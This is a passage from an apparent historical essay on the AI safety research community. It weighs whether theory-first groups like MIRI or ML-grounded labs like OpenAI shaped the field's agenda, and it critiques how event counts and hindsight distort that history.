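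That last detail is the best evidence for his view. An agent that maximises a reward is close to the idealised agent of MIRI's theory, so theorists may have steered even the experimenters towards that kind of system. But DeepMind's success with reinforcement learning is another explanation. Its Go program, trained partly by that method, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and a few months later Leike told students that reinforcement learning was the most promising route to general intelligence. People who had never studied decision theory had reason to agree. The reading lists from CHAI and 80,000 Hours also count against the idea that theory's prestige kept newcomers away from machine learning, since both organisations told them to learn it first.

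Ngo sees the opposite mistake. He thinks the field began to turn pragmatic around when OpenAI opened and Open Philanthropy became active, and that Christiano's writing did the most to persuade people. Christiano argued that general AI might come from existing methods, without new discoveries about the nature of intelligence, and that researchers should work on making such a system safe. Ngo accepts that the prediction has held up so far. But he objects that Christiano presented this work as the alternative to trying to understand intelligence, and so left out a third possibility, that theorists could help align a neural network somebody else had built. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, one of the mistakes Ngo describes is that people gave up clear thinking about general AI to conform to the concepts of machine learning.

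Ngo argues that the larger side did decide what others worked on, at least inside the companies. He says that the theoretical proposals of Christiano and others soon had little to do with the engineering that they and their colleagues did, and that someone who only wanted more capable AI would have chosen much of the same engineering. Ngo worked at two of these companies and now regrets trusting one of them, so he has inside knowledge but also a reason to judge harshly. Most of his evidence concerns language models after 2019. For the earlier years, he relies mainly on Christiano's decision to join OpenAI, where, he says, people took the accuracy of Christiano's predictions as support for the company's strategy.

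Hendrycks and Ngo disagree about which side had too much prestige, perhaps because each is describing the people around him. A theorist could have high standing on a forum and very little in a laboratory. Both think that safety research at the companies became hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable.

### Did OpenAI draw people away from theory?

In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Benjamin Hoffman made the most direct charge that a large organisation had changed what others worked on. He argued that if OpenAI's research brings superintelligence closer, OpenAI makes a dangerous race with DeepMind more likely. If it doesn't, which he thought more probable, OpenAI diverts attention and money from groups that do work on the problem, such as MIRI and FHI.

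Hoffman pointed to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was larger than its recent grants to MIRI, FHI, FLI and CHAI combined. He also worried that Holden Karnofsky would now give OpenAI much of the time he had for AI safety. He expected that long-term safety groups would eventually struggle to raise money, and that people new to the problem would find OpenAI first and have more trouble finding the theorists.

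His prediction about money did not come true for MIRI in this period. MIRI spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and roughly three times as much in 2019. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, several people who had grown rich from cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017. Without those gifts, the outcome might have been closer to what he feared.

The OpenAI grant can't be why donations from MIRI's usual supporters levelled off, because Peter, the investor who covered the field on his Bayesian Investor Blog, had already noted the change in December 2016, three months before the grant. He suspected that donors had given more readily when they saw two tribes, one worried about AI and one promoting it, and had lost some enthusiasm once mainstream researchers began to agree with MIRI. If he is right, MIRI lost some income because its ideas had spread. He thought this pattern of giving gave charities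 a bad incentive to present themselves as fighting a powerful enemy, which was part of his reason for donating to MIRI himself.

Hoffman was closer to right about people. MIRI expanded its research staff mainly by hiring engineers, and only a handful of its people worked publicly on agent foundations. Researchers had also moved from MIRI and FHI to the companies. It is harder to say whether they dropped the theorists' problems when they left. Christiano didn't, and Hoffman himself called him one of the most careful thinkers on AI safety.

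One commenter on Hoffman's post thought that OpenAI helped, because MIRI had often struggled to make people listen and they would take similar ideas more seriously from a laboratory that also did excellent AI research. Hoffman and the commenter could agree on every fact about grants and jobs and still disagree about influence, because Hoffman counts a theorist at OpenAI as a loss to theory, while the commenter thinks that theorist helps others take theory seriously.

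### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI changed its plans several times, which helps show how much the ML-grounded side could influence it. It turned from public outreach to mathematics in 2013 and added the machine-learning agenda in 2016. Larks thought the 2016 change might have been a mistake, because mainstream researchers could work on those problems more easily than on agent foundations, although he admitted that they mostly hadn't. A year later he found the change smaller than he had expected, since most of MIRI's published work was still theory. By then the researchers assigned to the new agenda had left.

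MIRI's 2016 turn towards ML did not last, although the ML-grounded side kept growing, which suggests that side's size did not decide what MIRI worked on. MIRI went back to agent foundations and began new projects, which it described in 2018 and for which it wanted software engineers. It kept nearly all the results private, so other groups could not have taken up those problems. In its annual account for 2019, MIRI admitted that progress had been slower than it expected. Larks gave this little weight, arguing that such reports mostly reflect how optimistic an organisation likes to sound.

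In 2024 MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy. The 2026 history says agent foundations lost prominence because MIRI changed its mission, and that nobody had solved its problems. Even if the move reflected a judgement against theory-first research, it would be poor evidence about who had influence in 2016. Donors could abandon a research programme entirely while every company in the field still used its vocabulary.

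### Why event counts and hindsight mislead

In the same history, foundations and strategy fell from 67 per cent of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, which seems to settle the matter.

But the 67 per cent represents only six events. The last period has about ten times as many events in total as the first, so its 6 per cent is roughly five events. The first period covers nine years and the last only two and a half, so the category's recorded rate rose from about 0.7 events a year to about two. Its share fell because the author recorded so many more events of other kinds.

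He gathered the recent years in detail from original documents but relied more on people's later recollections for the early years, so the counts partly reflect how hard he searched. The percentages are distorted if he missed some kinds of event more often than others. For example, if the first period contained six events in foundations and strategy and 30 relevant machine-learning papers, foundations and strategy made up 17 per cent of the total. A collector who found all six events but only three of the papers would report 67 per cent. People recalling AI safety's early years are probably more likely to remember the founding of MIRI and FHI than an obscure paper on robust control.

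A research direction can also remain in use after the history stops listing events for it. The last event listed for reward modelling, the technique of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, is from 2017, but the technique became a standard way to train language models. The history's author says that directions often disappear from the event list because mainstream researchers have absorbed them.

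Judging the past by which side eventually grew has a similar flaw. Deep learning's success after 2019 is a good reason to think that the ML-grounded groups had bet on the right kind of system, but it is much weaker evidence about where they got their problems. Interviewees for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) most often described disaster as a takeover by an unaligned AI, the story that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had done most to spread. They still shared the theorists' fear, but they had dropped most of the theorists' methods and were most excited about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), tests of models' behaviour, and governance.

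This suggests that the early theorists had lasting influence, though selection explains some of it. People who never found the takeover story plausible are less likely to work in AI safety, and so less likely to be interviewed about it. Some interviewees also rejected the story's assumptions and worried more about inequality, instability or a gradual loss of human control.

### What would have happened without either side

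A research group's full influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If someone else would have posed the problem of corrigibility in 2015 without MIRI, then MIRI's contribution was a year's head start. If nobody would have posed it before 2030, MIRI's contribution was the whole line of work. The published papers would look the same in both cases, so tracing citations cannot distinguish them.

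Larks tried to estimate this difference by asking, for each paper, whether AI researchers unconcerned about safety would probably have written it anyway. This method gives theory-first papers high marks almost automatically. Because it judges papers one at a time, it may also understate a group's total effect. In *evalu's shortform*, evalu argues that Yudkowsky and his early circle made a huge difference by tying AI safety to good habits of reasoning, and imagines that without them smart, passionate people would have followed fashion into unproductive work. One commenter partly agreed but gave some of the credit to effective altruists and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and neither offered a way to check their claims.

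The founding of the companies is the largest case. Hoffman says that Elon Musk took AI risk seriously after hearing arguments like those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and decided to act when Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told him that a superintelligent AI could simply follow people to Mars. Musk then helped to found OpenAI. If so, theorists helped to create one of the main centres of ML-grounded research, an influence that counts of citations or staff would miss. But Musk had other interests in AI, and investors were already funding deep learning on a large scale. A laboratory like OpenAI might well have been founded without Yudkowsky, though perhaps with no safety team.

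It is also unclear what theorists would have achieved with the money that went elsewhere. Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant to MIRI in 2016 because it doubted the research. In the comments on Ngo's *What just happened?*, two people who know the field well disagreed about what that grant would have funded. One argued that it would have paid for a plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team. The other asked for evidence that MIRI still had such a plan in 2016, and argued that the plan would have failed gracefully anyway because its first step was to solve agent foundations.

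We can partly check this for problems where some researchers had no contact with the safety community. Zhang and Cho came to one form of safe exploration through self-driving cars, so that line of work would probably have continued without *Concrete Problems*. There is no comparable group for corrigibility, because everyone who appears in its history here either worked in Berkeley, where MIRI is based, or had written papers with someone who had ties to MIRI.
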